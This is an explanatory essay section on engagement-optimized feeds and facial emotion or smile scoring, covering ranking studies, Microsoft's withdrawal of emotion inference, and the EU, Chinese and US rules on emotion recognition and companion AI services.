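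The best evidence on what people say they want from a feed comes from Twitter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users to rate posts from the site's engagement-based feed and posts they would have seen in a feed that showed the newest first. The engagement-based feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users slightly preferred the engagement-based posts overall, but not the political ones, which suggests that the algorithm served people worst where the content was most divisive.

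The researchers then reordered the posts by whether each user wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it also tended to favour posts from the user's own political side. A company that adopted this target might therefore get a calmer feed that shows people fewer opposing views. The experiment also used posts that users had already rated, rather than having people use the new feed for months, so it can't show whether they would have become happier or stayed on the site.

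Facebook's experience shows that a good aim also needs a good measure. In 2018, citing research on wellbeing, the company announced that it would favour meaningful interactions between people. In practice, its ranking gave weight to comments, shares and emoji reactions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company's own researchers found this ranking rewarded outrage, since people comment a lot when they are angry. Comments were a poor measure of meaningful interaction, much as smiles are a poor measure of happiness.

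Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, has proposed ways to avoid this. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020), he argues that companies should choose wellbeing measures with the communities their products affect, and use them to guide optimization. In *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2021), Stray and colleagues reviewed changes companies had made to recommenders and found that they usually fixed one problem at a time, typically by training a classifier on human labels, and seldom involved users. The paper recommends developing better measures, involving users in design and operation, building systems that learn values through interaction, and drawing on judgements people make after getting information and time to think.

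The company picks the question in a survey, and these proposals address that weakness. But they would be slow and expensive, and communities disagree about what a good life involves. Stray's approach is therefore more convincing as a way to choose and revise the target than as something a feed could compute every time it ranks a video.

### Where a face score may still help

A face score could be one input to a model that predicts people's answers. The developer should train the model with and without the score and compare both versions on the answers set aside for testing. If the score raises accuracy only from 66% to 66.3%, the gain hardly justifies filming people. The advertising study, where facial data added almost nothing to viewers' own ratings, suggests that such small gains may be common. The gain could be larger in products where people seldom answer questions.

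As with personal monitors, a safer use of facial expression is to decide when to ask users how they feel. The app would then act on their answers rather than their expressions. It should also ask at random times, because otherwise its record would leave out people whose faces show little, including many with Parkinson's disease.

Users should be able to see and correct what the software infers about them. A person labelled "angry" could reply that they were concentrating, and the app should accept that at once. European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, although lawyers dispute how far this extends to inferences. Corrections also help the developer find people for whom the software is repeatedly wrong. But many users won't bother to correct it, so the developer shouldn't treat a lack of corrections as evidence that the labels are right.

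The score should never be the only thing a system tries to raise, and giving it a small weight isn't automatically safe. If thousands of videos have nearly equal predicted ratings, even a tiny bonus for smiles will decide which one ranks first. Keeping the score out of the ranking formula avoids this, and loses little if the score wasn't improving the predictions.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

In June 2022, before any law required it to, Microsoft announced that its facial analysis service would stop inferring emotional states. New customers lost access to the feature immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using it. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, doubts about whether the inferences held across situations, regions and groups, and concerns about privacy.

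Microsoft also withdrew smile detection and estimates of age and gender. This went further than the scientific objection required, because software can detect a smile accurately without interpreting it. Microsoft made an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people, who can weigh a description of someone's face against that person's voice and words.

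### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as images of the face. Recital 18, part of the Act's introductory text, includes happiness, satisfaction and amusement among the emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A system that only counts smiles is therefore outside the definition, but it would be covered if it treated the count as a measure of happiness. The Facial Action Coding System makes the same distinction between a facial expression and the emotion inferred from it.

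The Act's *Recital 44*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and notes that expressions vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability as key shortcomings, which correspond to three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues used in 2019. Lawmakers nevertheless banned the technology only in certain settings and regulated it elsewhere.

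### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) quotes the exception for uses "intended for medical or safety reasons". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when all its conditions are met, so it does not cover a system that infers emotions outside work or education.

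The European Commission interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, but companies would be unwise to ignore them because they show how the Commission reads the law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes on its page *Prohibited practices*.

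According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include facial expressions and the way someone types, so the ban would not cover a system that infers mood only from the words in an email. The ban also protects workers but not customers. In an example from Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its staff's emotions, which is prohibited, with a narrow exception for training.

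Under the guidelines, the medical exception is narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or wellbeing at work, even to detect burnout or depression. A company therefore can't rely on it to sell employers a wellbeing monitor. This ban doesn't apply to a system that warns a tired driver to take a break, because fatigue isn't an emotion.

This matters because large companies are still interested in the idea. *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (The Irish Times, August 2026) cited patent records in reporting that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta were among the companies interested in collecting data on how people feel at work. *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes patent applications for technology that analyses voice, gestures and facial expressions. A patent application doesn't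 mean that a company will build the product, and Microsoft's doesn't show that it has reversed its 2022 decision.

InternetUA also cites a Pew Research Center finding that about 70% of people surveyed oppose emotion recognition at work. Tara Behrend, a professor quoted in the article, warns that constant observation can increase anxiety and contribute to burnout. Workers may also start managing their expressions to get better readings from the software, so an employer could record more smiling while staff feel worse.

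### Notice now, and stricter duties from December 2027

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal in the EU if people know about it. *Article 50*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a business or public body that uses such a system to inform the people exposed to it, no later than their first encounter with it. Certain lawful uses in criminal investigations are exempt. The law firm publisher Mondaq suggests that a video game that tracks emotions could show a prominent notice before play.

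This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the duty covers recordings analysed later as well as live video, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, the notice doesn't have to state the system's purpose. A company could comply with Article 50 by telling users that its feed reads emotions from their faces, without saying that it uses the results to choose their videos. Data protection law also requires the company to have a lawful basis for processing the data and to explain why it wants the data.

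The Act also classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and declare the system's accuracy. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A system already on the market by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

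The duty to declare accuracy may help less than it seems to, because "accuracy" can mean agreement with observers or with users. A buyer should ask which one the maker measured.

| Use in the EU | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An employer infers staff's moods from webcams | Banned |
| A school infers pupils' emotions from their faces | Banned, apart from medical or safety uses |
| A lorry's camera detects fatigue | Not emotion recognition |
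| A shop infers customers' emotions from their faces | Notice required, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| A feed infers users' happiness from their faces | Notice required, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| A chatbot infers mood only from the words people type | Outside the definition |
| An app counts smiles and infers nothing from them | Outside the definition |

The definition may not fully cover the feed that films a few thousand people and then predicts everyone else's smiles from the videos. The company would not use most users' faces to make the predictions, so on a plain reading it would have to give an emotion recognition notice only to the people it filmed. The Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques could still apply if the feed distorted people's behaviour and caused significant harm, but that would be much harder to prove than a missing notice.

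### China's rules for companion services

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued a draft regulation on humanlike AI services, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), that would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product. Providers would also have had to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

The final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, drop the general duty to assess emotions. Article 13 instead requires providers to identify safety risks promptly while protecting privacy, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Providers that discover a user is having extreme mood swings must respond with calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening crisis, such as suicide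 or self-harm, providers must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, summarizes this as a duty to detect emotional distress. That fairly describes what providers will have to do in practice, but the rules don't require a camera, and a service can look for signs of a crisis in what people write. Relying on faces alone would also produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users are in crisis, and software detects 80 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. Only about 7% of its 1,079 alarms would be correct. A provider that telephoned a relative each time would needlessly frighten about 1,000 families.

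The rules on objectives are more unusual. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Another article forbids pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. A companion that maximized users' smiles could break this rule even if every user enjoyed it. Providers also can't obstruct someone who wants to leave, which would cover many of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. They need separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

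Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that the rules cover only services with continuing emotional interaction, so customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt. The rules probably don't apply to foreign providers either. Services must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000). Fines of that size wouldn't deter a large company, though the power to suspend a service probably would.

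Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes Chen Liang, a law dean, who expects the rules to move companies away from maximizing engagement. Whether this happens will depend on how inspectors determine a service's goal. Companies can easily rewrite their stated aims, so inspectors would need to examine what the companies' models are trained to increase.

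### American biometric and companion laws

In the United States, the most relevant rules are state laws. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue for violations. It's less clear whether the Act covers software that measures a smile but can't identify anyone. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* that the Act doesn't cover face data that can't identify a person. A product that links its measurements to a recognizable face is therefore at much greater legal risk than one that stores only a count of smiles.

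Illinois also restricted emotion detection in August 2025, when its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. Therapists can still use AI for administrative work, so a clinic could use it to schedule sessions but not to score clients' facial expressions during them.

Laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with emergencies. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar protocol and adds protections for children, including reminders to take a break. From July 2027, it also requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and to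 use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

These companion laws don't require facial analysis or set a target for users' wellbeing. A company could follow every crisis protocol and still train its chatbot to keep people smiling for as long as possible.
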